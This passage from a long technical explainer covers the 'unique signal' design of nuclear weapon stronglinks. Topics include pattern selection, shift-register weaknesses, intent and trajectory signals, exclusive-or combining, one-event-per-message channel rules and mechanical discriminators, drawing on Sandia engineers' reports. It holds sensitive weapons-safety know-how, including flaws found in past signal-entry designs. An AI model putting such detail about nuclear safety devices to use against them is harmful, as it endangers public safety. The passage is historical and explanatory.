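But a very simple circuit almost generates F. A shift register is a row of storage cells that passes its contents along one place at each step and computes a new value to fill the gap. Electronics designers often use one to produce signals that look random. In Cooper's example the register has five cells, and the new value is B if the outputs from three and five steps earlier differ, and A if they agree. If the register starts with A, B, A, A, A, its first 24 outputs match F everywhere except the 23rd position. A stronglink built for F would still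 lock at that point, but the first 22 events would have given no protection against this circuit.

F does not quite prove that judgment is necessary, because its run of five Bs exceeds the written limit of four. Cooper's tabulation of run lengths stops at four, so it omits this run. But the limit on runs doesn't solve the underlying problem. The same register, started at another point in its 31-step cycle, produces 24 events with perfect balance, the same Pcalc and no run longer than four. This sequence would fail the rule that the two event types should have different runs, because the As and the Bs both have three single events and one run each of two, three and four. Cooper explains that such sameness is typical of these circuits.

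Designers also cannot judge a pattern only by the length of the shortest register that produces it. A typical random sequence of 24 events needs about 12 cells, and the goal is a number close to 24. F differs from the output of a trivial five-cell register only at the 23rd event, but producing F exactly takes 18 cells, so F scores better on this test than a typical random sequence.

Mueller and colleagues give another example of a pattern that, in their account, meets all the numerical rules but shouldn't be used:

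AABBBA AABABA AABBBA BABBBA

This pattern alternates groups of three As and three Bs, with the 10th and 19th events changed. A person looking for a rhythm can see it, but here too a written rule would have been enough. The last 14 events are the exact opposite of events 2 to 15, so a check for repeats with the As and Bs swapped should reject the pattern.

People had to notice each kind of regularity before anyone could write a rule against it. This is a stronger reason for human judgment than the two examples, since neither shows a pattern that satisfies every rule and that only a person could reject. Cooper recalls Curt Mueller asking whether someone who had got rid of three cockroaches on the kitchen floor would assume there were no others in the house. Experienced staff may therefore reject a pattern "on the basis of discomfort alone". Cooper concedes that one could argue for programming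 such feelings into a computer, but replies that forecasting all abnormal environments mathematically is extremely hard.

Letting people use judgment to reject a pattern does little harm, since a mistaken rejection only shortens the list of candidates. It is less reassuring when they use judgment to accept a pattern that misses a written goal, as the patterns in use did. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the risk of a shift register generating one of the patterns in use was minimal, but that these patterns were "not as invulnerable" to dependent processes as engineers had thought.

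### Which figures are bounds

Because the pattern is balanced, 2⁻²⁴ is an upper bound on the chance of producing it by accident if the events are independent and the bias stays the same throughout. If the bias changes, the chance can be higher. In E, the first half contains seven As and the second half five. If an accident slightly favored A in the first half and B in the second, in those proportions, the chance would rise from 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. A bias that switched completely at the end of every run would produce the pattern with certainty, but it would have to switch 12 times at the right moments.

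Pcalc is a bound in the same sense. It covers every accident in which each event's probability depends only on the previous event and those probabilities don't change. Without such assumptions, no mathematical bound lower than 1 is possible. Allan White of NASA shows in the 2003 study that a model with enough internal states can generate any chosen signal with probability 1. The designers argue that a process complicated enough to match a good pattern is very unlikely to arise by accident. White starts from the same idea, but treats it as an assumption about the world rather than a theorem.

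Averaging over many possible accidents doesn't avoid this difficulty. Cooper compares the problem to tossing coins that have been bent in unknown ways. If every degree of bias is equally likely and each coin is bent independently, the average chance of 24 heads is exactly 2⁻²⁴. But nobody has established either condition. If all 24 coins instead share one unknown bias, the average chance of 24 heads is one in 25. Cooper also tries assuming nothing about the biases, so each probability can lie anywhere from zero to one. The probability of the whole pattern can then also lie anywhere from zero to one, so this method cannot show that a design meets a requirement.

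The figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ is an estimate of how far dependence might weaken the pattern. It is higher than Pcalc and so more cautious, but it is not the maximum for any stated set of accidents.

### Why 24 events

Designers chose 24 events by starting from the target failure probability for each safety subsystem, which Mueller and colleagues give as less than 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. The signal is meant to contribute almost nothing to this probability, because lengthening a pattern is far easier than improving a switch that has to survive a crash. The pattern also had to tolerate unrecognized weaknesses that could raise its failure probability by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

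With Pcalc at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, a loss of that size leaves a probability between about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher figure is about an eighth of a 10⁻³ target but slightly exceeds a 10⁻⁴ target, so the signal's share would no longer be insignificant under the stricter target. Cooper's 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ lies within this range and is a fortieth of the looser target or a quarter of the stricter one.

Would a shorter pattern have been enough? A balanced pattern of 20 events has a Pcalc of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If unrecognized weaknesses made it a thousand times more likely, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻³, above even the looser target. Twenty-four is therefore the shortest multiple of four that stays below 10⁻³ after the full allowance. (This applies to a stronglink that permits a single try. One that can be reset and tried again needs a longer pattern, such as the 47 events of an older model.)

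The calculation makes 24 look less arbitrary, but the thousandfold allowance is a judgment. With only a hundredfold allowance, 20 events would also stay below 10⁻³. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the number is "not entirely based on probability calculations" and say that it has proven prudent and adequate. Experience supports that claim only weakly, because a somewhat shorter pattern would very probably have had the same clean record.

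## How the signal is generated and entered

Pcalc and the other figures for a pattern apply only if an accident has to build the pattern one event at a time. If the pattern is already stored in the memory of a cockpit console, a fault only has to release it, and the carefully chosen order gives no protection. Mueller and colleagues therefore warn that a badly designed source can undermine all the other safety work.

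Designers also assume that nothing can reliably stop a signal once it has entered the system, because the equipment between the console and the weapon is unpredictable in a crash. After someone enters the signal, designers must stop counting the corresponding stronglink as protection against accidents. They cannot rely on a circuit to detect and block an accidental entry, because the same accident may have damaged that circuit.

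### Keeping the pattern out of the system

All the information in the pattern should therefore stay physically separate from the weapon system until someone wants to enable the stronglink. Mueller and his co-authors call this "vital information separation", and they want the gap to be large and easy to see. The separated part must contain every event, because if a console held 20 of the 24 events and the operator supplied the other four, a random source would have a one in sixteen chance of completing the pattern.

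One way to separate the pattern is to store it in a read-only memory key, a plug with a chip that holds the 24 events in order. A tape cassette, a smart card or a printed bar code would also work. The operator inserts the key into a reader and may also have to press an "enter" button. The reader takes the first event from the key and sends it toward the weapon, then goes on to the next.

The reader can translate an event into an electrical pulse or a digital message, but it contains nothing about the order. In a fire, an empty reader is no more likely to produce the pattern than any other burning equipment. Its designers can therefore build it to work in normal conditions, without having to show how it would behave in a crash. This is true only if the reader handles one event at a time. A reader that first copied the whole key into its own memory would put the pattern inside the system, where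 it might remain after the operator removed the key. (A similar ban on stored patterns applies to the communication channel.)

The gap isolates information at the console, much as the barrier isolates energy at the weapon. Between the two, safety depends on incompatibility.

A key also changes how the system guards against human carelessness. Nobody enters a long sequence by accident, but inserting a key takes one movement, so the safeguard is to keep the key elsewhere and make the operator fetch it. Mueller and colleagues add precautions such as a seal wire that shows whether anyone has used the reader, and mechanical features that make a casual bump harmless. They have in mind a "friendly fiddler" rather than a determined adversary.

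### A cockpit generator and its tester

In the 1970s, the signal in American aircraft came from a cockpit unit called the DCU-201 or DCU-218 Aircraft Controller. Over many seconds, it sent a fixed series of pulses to a mechanical switch in the weapon. This switch, the MC2969, was the first stronglink. It was resettable and had a 47-event pattern.

The Air Force needed to know that the controller worked, and asked Sandia for a device that would accept a correct signal and reject a faulty one. *CM-458/U Signal Comparator* (Merritt and Kestly, 1980) describes the device, a sealed box weighing about ten pounds. Technicians connected it to the weapon's cable at the pylon, where the aircraft carries the bomb, so the test covered the aircraft's wiring as well as the controller.

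The comparator took the weapon's place electrically. It checked each pulse's voltage, duration and position in the sequence, as well as the gap that followed. It ignored disturbances too brief to move the real switch. A pulse of the wrong length ended the test. If the whole series was correct, the comparator sent the controller the response a weapon would have sent.

Sandia proposed the design in June 1975. In February 1976, the engineers found that the original pulse lengths didn't suit the mechanics of the MC2969, so they changed the pulses and altered the comparator to match. They could make this change late because safety doesn't depend on the format of an event. The Air Force received 56 comparators in 1977, at about $4,500 each.

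The comparator mainly checked reliability. Merritt and Kestly write that it ignored pulses that were out of sequence or on the wrong line, whereas a stronglink would treat such a pulse as a wrong event and lock. Taken literally, their description means that a successful test showed that all the right pulses had arrived, but did not rule out extra pulses that would have locked a real weapon.

### Eight keystrokes for 47 events

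A person can't be expected to enter 47 events one by one without a mistake, so some designers used the keyboards already on aircraft to enter the signal in a compressed form.

The MC2969's pattern made this easy because its 47 events fall into only eight runs. In one design, the operator pressed eight keys in turn on a 16-key keypad, each giving the length of one run. A counter loaded that number and sent one pulse for each step as it counted down to zero. The circuit then switched to the other type of event for the next keystroke. A single press could send up to 15 events.

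The analysts who defended this design assumed that an accident would choose each of the eight keystrokes independently, with all 16 keys equally likely. The chance of a correct entry would then be

(1/16)⁸ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Cooper replaced this with a model that he considered only slightly more complex. He counted only the seven keys that the correct entry uses, which gives the first keystroke a chance of 1/7. For each later keystroke he assumed a probability of 1/2 or 3/4, based on the layout of the keypad. The result is

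1/7 × (1/2)⁴ × (3/4)³ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³,

or about one in 265. That is some 16 million times the designers' figure, and it is too high for a subsystem that must fail less than once in a thousand accidents.

Cooper's model is also open to challenge. It makes the severe assumption that an accident never touches the nine unused keys, and he says the result isn't assured. He argues that the original figure offered no real assurance because a modest change in the assumptions moved it by seven orders of magnitude. Perry D'Antonio, another Sandia engineer, asked the analysts whether they would consider the keypad even safer if many more unused keys surrounded it. By their method, doubling the number of keys to 32 would have made the design look 256 times safer without changing what an accident might do to the keys in use.

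The worst case is even higher if each keystroke can depend on the previous one. Nearly every key in the entry has only one successor, and the pair counts that Mueller and colleagues tabulate give a Pcalc of 1/4.

The compression also meant that the circuit expanding the keystrokes could not produce many of the wrong signals that would have locked the stronglink and made the weapon safe. There are about 141 trillion possible sequences of 47 events, but eight keystrokes can represent only about 4.3 billion combinations. An accident might easily produce simple alternation, which would lock the stronglink at once or within a few events, but alternation has far too many runs to be entered on the keypad. Only about 2 per cent of the keystroke combinations produce exactly 47 events, and some of the rest could leave the stronglink partly advanced without locking it.

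Designers often placed the expanding circuit close to the weapon, so the channel leading to it carried eight keystrokes rather than 47 separate events. The equipment along that channel therefore lost the protection of the pattern.

A keyboard could satisfy the principles if it had one key for A and one for B, and the operator pressed a key separately for every event. Mueller and colleagues dismiss this as obviously impractical for the operator. They conclude that no keyboard can meet both the safety and the human requirements, so they prefer the key to a keyboard.

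### Five keystrokes for two signals

In a later design, software was to produce two signals of 24 events each from five digits. The operator selected a mode, pressed five number keys and then pressed "enter". The software stored the digits. Then, 96 times, it selected four of them in a changing order and combined them with a constant from a stored table. This produced 48 event messages with their error-checking codes.

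Cooper traced the individual bits and found that most had no effect on the stronglinks, although the process looks like a thorough scrambling of the input. Of the 16 information bits in each message, 11 dealt with matters such as the message type. The other five were supposed to define the event, but the system in effect discarded four of them, and the fifth depended only on whether one of the digits was odd or even.

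Each digit in a correct entry could therefore be replaced by any of the four others that were also odd, or also even. Of the 100,000 possible five-digit entries, 5⁵ or 3,125 would have operated both stronglinks. A random entry had a one in 32 chance of success, compared with about one in 280 trillion for 48 random events. (These odds leave out the mode selection and the "enter" key, which an accident would also have to supply.)

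The design also broke the separation rule, though this was hard to see. A pair of 24-event signals contains 48 two-way choices. The operator's digits determined only five of them, and the software and its table already contained the rest. Both signals also came from the same five keystrokes, so anything that reproduced one would have reproduced the other, and the two stronglinks were no longer independent.

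Cooper doesn't suggest that the designers intended any of this. They didn't see it because the software was so complex. He regards a correct entry with no repeated key as an immediate danger sign, because each keystroke can then completely determine the next.

### Signals from flight

In early systems with two stronglinks, only one responded to an intent signal from the crew. The other responded to a trajectory signal, which the weapon generated or released when its sensors detected launch and flight conditions. Mueller and colleagues note that these names can mislead because a person also has to start the flight. Every signal must therefore be traceable to a human decision.

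A flight sensor can be useful without generating a pattern. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes a missile whose firing system has a launch accelerometer and two stronglinks. The accelerometer closes several circuits during the boost phase, but only if the missile performs as required. The stronglinks, each with its own unique signal, guard against an accident that bypasses the accelerometer and supplies power.

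Turning sensor readings into 24 unrelated events is much harder. Designers tried lanyard pulls, battery activation, wing deployment, motor firing and the detection of S-shaped turns. Cooper objects that most of these events are not independent and that they often happen in a fixed order. One cause can set off the whole series, as the bomber's breakup did for Weapon 1 at Goldsboro.

Some designers tried to make the sensors more selective. The system would produce the correct event only if the weapon was within a narrow range of altitude or speed at a particular moment, and otherwise it would produce the opposite event. But a weapon lying on the ground might fail every test and so produce the exact opposite of the correct pattern. A single fault that swapped the two types of event would then turn this into the correct pattern.

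With a trajectory signal, the launch command and the conditions that release the signal also become critical to safety. Engineers have to show that an accident will not imitate them, and a main purpose of the unique signal was to avoid that kind of analysis. An intent signal does not depend on flight conditions.

### Adding the crew's signal

Sandia's safety engineers wanted human intent behind both stronglinks, but the Defense Department provided only one intent signal. In the late 1970s, during development of the B77 and B83 bombs, the engineers introduced a compromise called intent enablement. The crew's signal still operated the intent stronglink, but the system also combined that signal with the flight signal, event by event, and sent the result to the trajectory stronglink.

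The combination uses a logical operation called exclusive-or. If two events differ, the output is an A, and if they are the same, it is a B. Suppose a toy stronglink has the pattern A, B, B, A. The crew's signal might be A, A, B, A and the flight signal B, A, B, B:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | A | A | B | A |
| Flight | B | A | B | B |
| Output | A | B | B | A |

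Neither input is the correct pattern. If the crew enters nothing and the crew's input stays fixed at one type, the flight signal passes through either unchanged or with its types swapped, and the stronglink locks in both cases.

Other ways of combining the signals would introduce a bias. An "and" operation, for instance, gives an A only when both inputs are A, so two random inputs produce an A just a quarter of the time. Exclusive-or turns random inputs into a random output. Let the probability that a crew event is correct be 1/2 + α, and the probability that a flight event is correct be 1/2 + β. The output is correct when both inputs are correct or both are wrong. If the inputs are independent, this has probability

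(1/2 + α)(1/2 + β) + (1/2 − α)(1/2 − β) = 1/2 + 2αβ.

If either input is random, α or β is zero, so the output is also random, however biased the other input is. For example, if an accident produces the correct flight event 90 per cent of the time and the correct crew event 60 per cent of the time, the output is correct 58 per cent of the time.

The drawback is that two errors in the same position cancel. Each output event can arise in two ways, so 2²⁴ pairs of input patterns produce any given 24-event pattern, or 8,388,608 if we ignore which input is which. Could two simple patterns that are easy to generate by accident combine into a carefully chosen one?

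Cooper and colleagues report that Roy Baty searched every such pair for the seven 24-event patterns then in use. He scored each input on its runs and on its balance of events and event pairs. The best possible score was 100, and the patterns in use scored between 94 and 100. An accident must produce both inputs, so the higher-scoring input in each pair matters most for safety. The lowest score for that input across all the pairs was 46.

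The study found no obvious safety concern, but it reported that nobody had fully validated the score. The score is based on much the same properties that Cooper's pattern F has, yet a five-cell shift register almost generates F. A high score therefore can't show that an input is hard for a simple circuit to produce.

A missile design that Cooper criticizes combined the two sources differently. The crew's action sent a single 32-bit number to the missile's processor. Sixteen checks during the mission each added a value to that number, and the last 24 bits of the total became the pattern. The checks were meant to confirm the flight, but two of them had nothing to do with it. Each added value was also a simple shift of the previous one, so repeating the first two would have completed the pattern. The checks that supplied those two values both came before the missile flew.

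Cooper explains why a single number is a poor starting point with an analogy from Stan Spray, one of the originators of the unique signal. If a roulette wheel has one sector for each of the 16.8 million patterns and favors the correct sector, no choice of pattern can compensate. If the wheel instead has only an A and a B and is spun 24 separate times, a balanced pattern protects against any constant bias.

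### Two signals from people

Intent enablement had a more basic weakness than the arithmetic of exclusive-or, because the same crew signal operated one stronglink and supplied half of the input for the other. An accident that reproduced this signal would have opened the first stronglink and left the flight signal as the only input still needed to open the second. Cooper calls the method an interim solution.

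By the early 1980s, Sandia's goal was double intent, in which people enter two separate signals with unrelated patterns, preferably from keys. The first signal operates the intent stronglink. In the preferred version, the system combines the second signal with a flight signal to operate the trajectory stronglink. Once the crew has entered both signals, the intent stronglink no longer offers protection, but the trajectory stronglink still lacks part of its input until the weapon flies.

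| Arrangement | Intent stronglink | Trajectory stronglink | Where used or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intent and trajectory signals | Crew's signal | Flight signal | Early systems |
| Intent enablement | Crew's signal | Same crew signal combined with flight signal | B77 and B83 development |
| Double intent | First crew signal | Second crew signal, preferably combined with flight signal | Pershing II; planned for Sea Lance, SRAM II and SRAM T |

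Pershing II, an Army missile, was the first system to use a form of double intent. The W89 and W91 warheads, intended for the SRAM II and SRAM T missiles, would have accepted two intent signals, but neither entered service. Even in those designs, the signals' independence would have begun only at the warhead. The Air Force agreed to more keystrokes for SRAM II and provided two signals, which Cooper describes as separate but not independent. He still considers the change a step in the right direction.

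An extra stronglink could have served the same purpose as the exclusive-or circuit, with one switch for the crew's signal and another in series for the flight signal. Cooper mentions this option but notes that a second stronglink would cost much more than a logic gate.

### Patterns for testing and training

Crews need to practice sending a signal, and technicians need to check that the equipment can carry it. Mueller and colleagues rule out using the real pattern in routine tests, even though usually no live weapon is connected. Faulty insulation or logic could send the pattern to the wrong place. Some part of a complex system might also store it without anyone knowing, and still hold it when a live weapon was connected later.

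They recommend a pattern that breaks the rules for a unique signal as plainly as possible:

ABB ABB ABB ABB ABB ABB ABB ABB

The test pattern has twice as many Bs as As, and a circuit with a three-step cycle can generate it without error. No properly chosen unique signal resembles it, so a stored copy would lock up a stronglink that received it. Its events have the same format as real ones, so the test still exercises the whole channel. A second test with the As and Bs swapped confirms that the channel can carry either type in every position.

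Another reason for the rule is that equipment may fail to erase a pattern from memory after a test, and the person who should check may not notice. Cooper adds that after a power glitch or a burst of radiation, memory may return to the data it has held most often, even in chips that are supposed to lose their contents when the power goes off. If crews trained with the real pattern every week, a damaged system would be more likely to produce the correct signal. If they train with the regular pattern, the memory would tend to return to that pattern instead, which is harmless.

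The CM-458/U comparator doesn't fit this rule, since it checked the real pattern after it had passed through the aircraft's wiring. This check could confirm that the source contained the right events in the right order, which a regular test pattern cannot do. A separated key reduces the conflict between following the rule and checking the source, because technicians could in principle check the key's contents on equipment that never connects to a weapon system. Mueller and colleagues allow the real signal in factory tests, but only with extreme care to erase every trace afterwards.

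## How the signal travels to the weapon

An event may pass through connectors, long cables, a digital bus and several computers, which together make up the communication channel between the reader that takes the operator's key and the stronglink in the weapon. Nobody can predict in detail what this equipment will do in a crash or a fire. According to Spray and Cooper, the great benefit of the unique signal is that it makes such predictions unnecessary. The wires and computers can be ordinary ones, without special design, analysis or testing for accidents. Only the separated key that holds the pattern and the stronglink that recognizes it need that treatment.

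This exemption holds only if the channel never contains more than one event at a time and has no information about the order. Spray and Cooper set three rules:

- send each event individually;
- keep no knowledge of the correct pattern anywhere in the channel;
- process every event in the same way as all the others.

A damaged computer may lose, delay or repeat the event it is holding, or turn an A into a B. If it has no record of the other events, these faults make it no more likely to produce the full pattern than any other stray source of As and Bs.

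### One event at a time

The first rule prevents a single action from producing several events, which would invalidate the probabilities calculated for the pattern.

The rule also protects the order of the events, because a network can't rearrange them if only one is in the channel at a time. Many networks store data and forward it later, sometimes in a different order, and a damaged network may reorder it unpredictably.

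Stan Spray explained the rule in the late 1980s with an analogy that Cooper retells. Someone has to send a critical message by telephone, and the message is the word "Albuquerque". A fault may connect the receiver to other people's conversations. Some of those people may well mention Albuquerque, and nobody can forbid the word or estimate how often it will come up. If one call carries the whole word, one crossed line can deliver it by accident. If the sender instead makes eleven calls with one letter in each, the lines have to cross eleven times and supply the right letter every time. (The word would still make a poor unique signal, partly because it uses seven different letters and so needs seven types of event.)

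In Spray and Cooper's telephone example, a sender who relies on the network to carry a whole message must know how the network routes calls, whether it splits messages into packets, and how all of this changes in an accident. Sending only one letter per call removes the need to know any of this.

Cooper also gives a numerical example that he says surprises almost everyone. A wheel has four equal sectors, each filled with a number drawn at random from 0, 1, 2 and 3, so some numbers may appear more than once and others not at all. The wheel represents a channel with a fixed but unknown bias.

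In a single-message design, one spin has to produce one particular number, such as 2. The chance is 1/4, averaged over all the ways of filling the wheel. In a two-message design, the first spin has to produce any odd number and the second any even number. The chance of this is lower than the 1/4 given by multiplying 1/2 by 1/2.

There are 16 equally likely ways to fill the four sectors with odd and even numbers. In two of them, all the sectors are alike and the wheel can never produce one of each. In eight, the split is three to one, and the chance of odd followed by even is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. In the other six, the split is two to two and the chance is 1/4. The average is

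(2/16 × 0) + (8/16 × 3/16) + (6/16 × 1/4) = 3/16.

Both spins use the same wheel, so if the first gives an odd number, the wheel probably has more odd sectors than even ones, and the second spin is more likely to be odd. This makes the chance of two odd numbers in a row 5/16, which is worse than with the single-message design. Sending events separately therefore helps only if the pattern also switches between event types, as a balanced pattern does.

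The difference between 3/16 and 1/4 is small, and it doesn't become dramatic for a longer signal. If the same four-sector wheel has to produce a pattern of 12 odd and 12 even numbers in 24 spins, the average chance is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. For one spin of a wheel with 2²⁴ sectors, filled at random in the same way, it is 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. What matters more is how bad an unlucky wheel can be:

| Chance of a match on a given wheel | One spin, one particular number | Two spins, odd then even | Two spins, odd then odd |
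|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% of wheels | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 1/16 | – | – | 25% |
| 3/16 | – | 50% | – |
| 1/4 | 42.2% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1/2 | 21.1% | – | – |
| 9/16 | – | – | 25% |
| 3/4 | 4.7% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.4% | – | 6.25% |
| **Average** | **1/4** | **3/16** | **5/16** |

With a single message, about a quarter of the wheels give at least a 1/2 chance of success, and one wheel in 256 makes success certain. With two messages of different types, no wheel gives a chance above 1/4, so an engineer who can't inspect the wheel has good reason to prefer the two-message design.

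The wheel is still an optimistic model of an accident, because its bias doesn't change between spins. Cooper shows that the sum of three oscillations, sampled 24 times, can exactly match a pattern in use. Sending the events separately doesn't rule out such a source, but the source has to keep delivering the right event in each message until the pattern is complete.

Sandia National Laboratories has also described independent messages as a more general technique, and has suggested unique signals for controlling critical operations outside weapons.

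### No knowledge in the channel

Storing the pattern in the channel can do harm in two ways. A fault may send the stored copy to the stronglink, or a device may use the copy to filter out wrong events, which prevents the stronglink from locking on them.

Suppose the toy switch with the pattern A, B, B, A is connected to a damaged circuit that produces A, B, A, B, A and so on. The switch should lock at the third event. But suppose a device in the channel stores the pattern and, to improve reliability, discards any event that doesn't fit. It passes the first A and B, drops the second A, then passes the next B and A, so the switch receives its full pattern by the circuit's fifth event. With such a filter, a random source would complete a 24-event pattern after an average of only 48 events.

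Spray and Cooper therefore extend the ban beyond complete copies of the pattern to any information that would supply part of it or identify a wrong one. They suggest asking what would have to change in the channel if the weapon used a different pattern. Any part that would need changing contains information about the current one. The software that expanded five keystrokes into two signals fails this test, because a new pair of patterns would have required a new table of constants.

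### Every event alike

Under the third rule, no component of the channel may count the events, and no event may carry a number showing its place in the sequence. Network engineers routinely number their messages, but a memory device in this channel might use such numbers to sort the events. If an accident produced the right events in the wrong order, the channel would then deliver them in the right order.

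The channel passes on events one at a time and does not need to count them. Only the source and the discriminator have to determine when the sequence is complete.

A digital link may send the same message several times to make sure it arrives, so the receiver has to distinguish a repeated B from a second B. Spray and Cooper recommend a one-bit flag, which the sender reverses for each new event. In the toy pattern A, B, B, A, the flags would be 0, 1, 0, 1. If the flag is unchanged, the receiver treats the message as a repeat. If it has changed, the receiver moves on to the new event and cannot return to the earlier one. The flag reveals whether an event's position is odd or even, which is far too little information to restore a scrambled sequence.

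Engineers may change an event's format along the way, for example from a pulse on a wire to a digital message and later back to a pulse. The device that translates each event must send it on before accepting another, and must use the same translation at every position.

### From wires to buses

Early systems followed the first rule almost automatically because they sent short and long 28-volt pulses over a single wire, which cannot carry several pulses at once or change their order.

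By the mid-1980s, Cooper writes, it was clear that weapons would communicate with aircraft and other carriers through digital links. The carriers' computers used words of up to 32 bits, and one message could contain many words. A single 32-bit word could hold all 24 events, and communications engineers were tempted to send them that way.

Spray and Cooper describe two dangers in doing so. A computer stores a word in memory as a number, so one mistaken retrieval could produce the whole pattern, even if the software had stored that number for an unrelated purpose. A digital bus is a line that many devices share, and each message carries the address of its intended recipient. If a receiver accepted a message addressed to another device, and the message happened to contain the 24 events, that one mistake would supply the complete signal.

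No calculation based on the pattern alone can determine how likely this is. In its 1988 study of dependence, Sandia National Laboratories calls such estimates deceptive because the likelihood depends on the other traffic in the channel. An aircraft's bus may carry navigation data, status reports and weapon commands, and any software update can change that traffic.

The remedy is to let the largest unit that the equipment handles in one operation represent only one event. This unit is the word inside a processor and the message on a bus. Software can also work with single bits, but the rule applies to the full word because one operation can move all of it. Using a whole message for each choice between A and B adds little load to a modern bus, because there are only 24 short messages and they are sent very rarely. The computers in the channel then only translate the signal between formats.

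Curt Mueller was the first to point out that combined messages broke the rules, and Milt Vernon was the first to raise the need for separate messages with the Defense Department. Five department managers at Sandia then reviewed the question. In a letter of 18 September 1989, three directors told the chair of a project officers' group that the laboratory had concluded that the 24 events of each intent signal "need to be sent as one event per message". They wrote that this rule would minimize the number of safety-critical components and remove the need to analyze how the communication system behaves in accidents.

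The directors called this approach conservative. A combined message would not necessarily be dangerous, but to show that a particular one was safe, engineers would have to do the analysis that the unique signal was invented to avoid. The letter referred to systems with two intent signals, although Cooper considers its reasoning general. Sandia National Laboratories held to this view, and its summary of the 2003 study by Cooper and colleagues reports new evidence of the risk in combining events and the improvement from separating them.

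The first edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* replaced a regulation of May 1990 and covered the evaluation of software as well as equipment. Software now has a separate mandatory manual, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), amended in August 2022. Under the companion criteria for weapon systems, Air Force safety specialists must also approve changes to ordinary equipment that could affect software or the features that keep a weapon under control. Software in nuclear weapon systems therefore remains under formal safety rules, but the scope of the manuals does not show whether those rules still require one event per message. The 1989 letter is not evidence of current Air Force policy.

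### Error correction and encryption

Digital links commonly add codes that detect or repair errors, and many encrypt their data. Both processes may act on individual events if they treat every event the same way, but they may not act on the pattern as a whole.

Suppose a link sends an A as 000 and a B as 111. If noise changes one bit and 010 arrives, the receiver can treat it as an A, because it differs from 000 in one place and from 111 in two. The receiver now accepts more digital words as an A, but this does no more harm than accepting a broad range of pulses as an A.

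If words have an even number of bits, a garbled word can be equally close to A and B. For example, if A is 0000 and B is 1111, the word 0011 is a tie, so the software needs another rule to choose between them. Spray and Cooper are wary of such rules because they could conceal knowledge of the pattern. In the worst case, a table would convert each garbled message into the correct event for its place in the sequence, and 24 bursts of noise would produce the complete signal. One way to avoid ties is for the software to read the event type from a single designated bit and ignore the rest.

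A code that protected all 24 events together would be much worse. The equipment would have to hold all the events at once, which breaks the first rule, and it would correct wrong sequences that should lock the stronglink. A receiver that could correct one wrong event anywhere in the pattern would in effect accept 25 sequences instead of one. If it could correct two, it would accept 301.

Security sometimes requires the signal to cross an encrypted link. Spray and Cooper allow this if the equipment encrypts each block of data independently of the others and each block represents one event. If one block contained the whole pattern, a fault that released that block would deliver the entire signal, however strong the cipher.

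Encryption does not improve safety in an accident. It keeps information from people who shouldn't have it, but the pattern is usually unclassified, and secrecy does not protect against a fire. The equipment also has to decrypt each event before the last stretch of wire to the stronglink, because the discriminator responds to analog pulses. A short circuit in that wire can produce an A or a B without any key.

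Spray and Cooper imagine an accident that connects a voice circuit to those wires. The discriminator would respond only to how long the operator held down the microphone key, so "Yes!" and "No!" would register as the same short pulse. An encrypted message on the wires would likewise register only as an A, a B or nothing. Encryption or a digital signature check farther up the channel can't change what happens on this last stretch, where the only protection is the required order of events.

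## How the stronglink recognizes the pattern and locks on an error

Each event reaches the stronglink as a pulse of current, which the stronglink must turn into a movement that either takes it one step toward opening or prevents it from opening. Plummer and Greenwood divide the device into four parts. A driver converts the pulses into motion, a discriminator compares that motion with the pattern, an energy control element opens or blocks the path into the exclusion region, and a status monitor shows whether the device is safe or enabled.

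### From pulse to motion

Kenderdine's *A Unidirectional Rotary Solenoid as Applied to Stronglinks* describes the usual driver, a pair of solenoids. A solenoid is a coil that acts as a magnet while current flows through it. The magnet turns a small rotor and stretches a spring. As the rotor turns, a catch called a pawl picks up a new tooth on a ratchet wheel. When the current stops, the spring pulls the rotor back and the pawl moves the wheel one position, which stands for one event. A pulse too weak to turn the rotor doesn't move the wheel, so it counts as a non-event.

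Most stronglinks have one solenoid for A and another for B, each on its own circuit. One production model has a single solenoid that releases a clockwork mechanism, and the length of the pulse determines whether the mechanism registers an A or a B.

Solenoids and motors give no protection by themselves because ordinary current can operate them, as it could the motor of the old arm/safe switch. According to Plummer and Greenwood, this is why the discriminator sits between the driver and the energy control element.

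### A pattern in steel

In one common type of discriminator, a wheel carries two rows of teeth around its rim, one for As and one for Bs. Wherever one row has a tooth, the other has a gap. Each row has to pass through its own gate, and when one gate opens, the other closes.

A wheel for the toy pattern A, B, B, A would have teeth at positions 1 and 4 in the A row and at positions 2 and 3 in the B row. Suppose an A arrives first. The A gate is open and the B gate is closed, so as the wheel turns, the first tooth in the A row passes through the open gate while a gap in the B row passes the closed one. If the second event is another A, the gates stay as they were. The tooth at position 2 in the B row then hits the closed B gate and stops the wheel. The jammed tooth keeps that gate from opening again, which leaves the discriminator in lockup.

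Another type uses the pawl itself to lock. Its ratchet wheel has shallow teeth, which the pawl can drive, and deep "penalty" teeth, which it must skip. After a wrong event, the pawl drops into a deep tooth and gets stuck.

Kenderdine worked on a third type in the late 1980s, with one set of gears for As and another for Bs. Both sets turn in the same direction, so their teeth move toward each other where the gears meet. If the events come in the right order, each tooth moves out of the way before the opposing one arrives. A wrong event pushes two teeth against each other, and since neither gear can turn backward, both stop permanently. He considered this safer than the older types, in which the strength of the restraint varies with the position of the gate or the depth of the pawl.

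In all three designs, the wrong event itself moves the parts into the position that locks them. Lockup therefore doesn't depend on a separate circuit to detect the error and respond while a fire is damaging the weapon.

No electrical input can undo a lockup in a single-try stronglink, so someone has to gain access to the device and reset it by hand. This makes the weapon less reliable, because one wrong event during a legitimate entry is enough to disable it. Kenderdine writes that engineers could return a stronglink to its starting position electrically for tests, but only after it had received its full correct signal. Cooper later gives a stricter rule for modern designs, which allows no electrical reset.

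A stronglink that left the factory partly advanced would need fewer correct events to open, so two independent checks, one electrical and one by X-ray, verify its starting position.

### Why the comparison is mechanical

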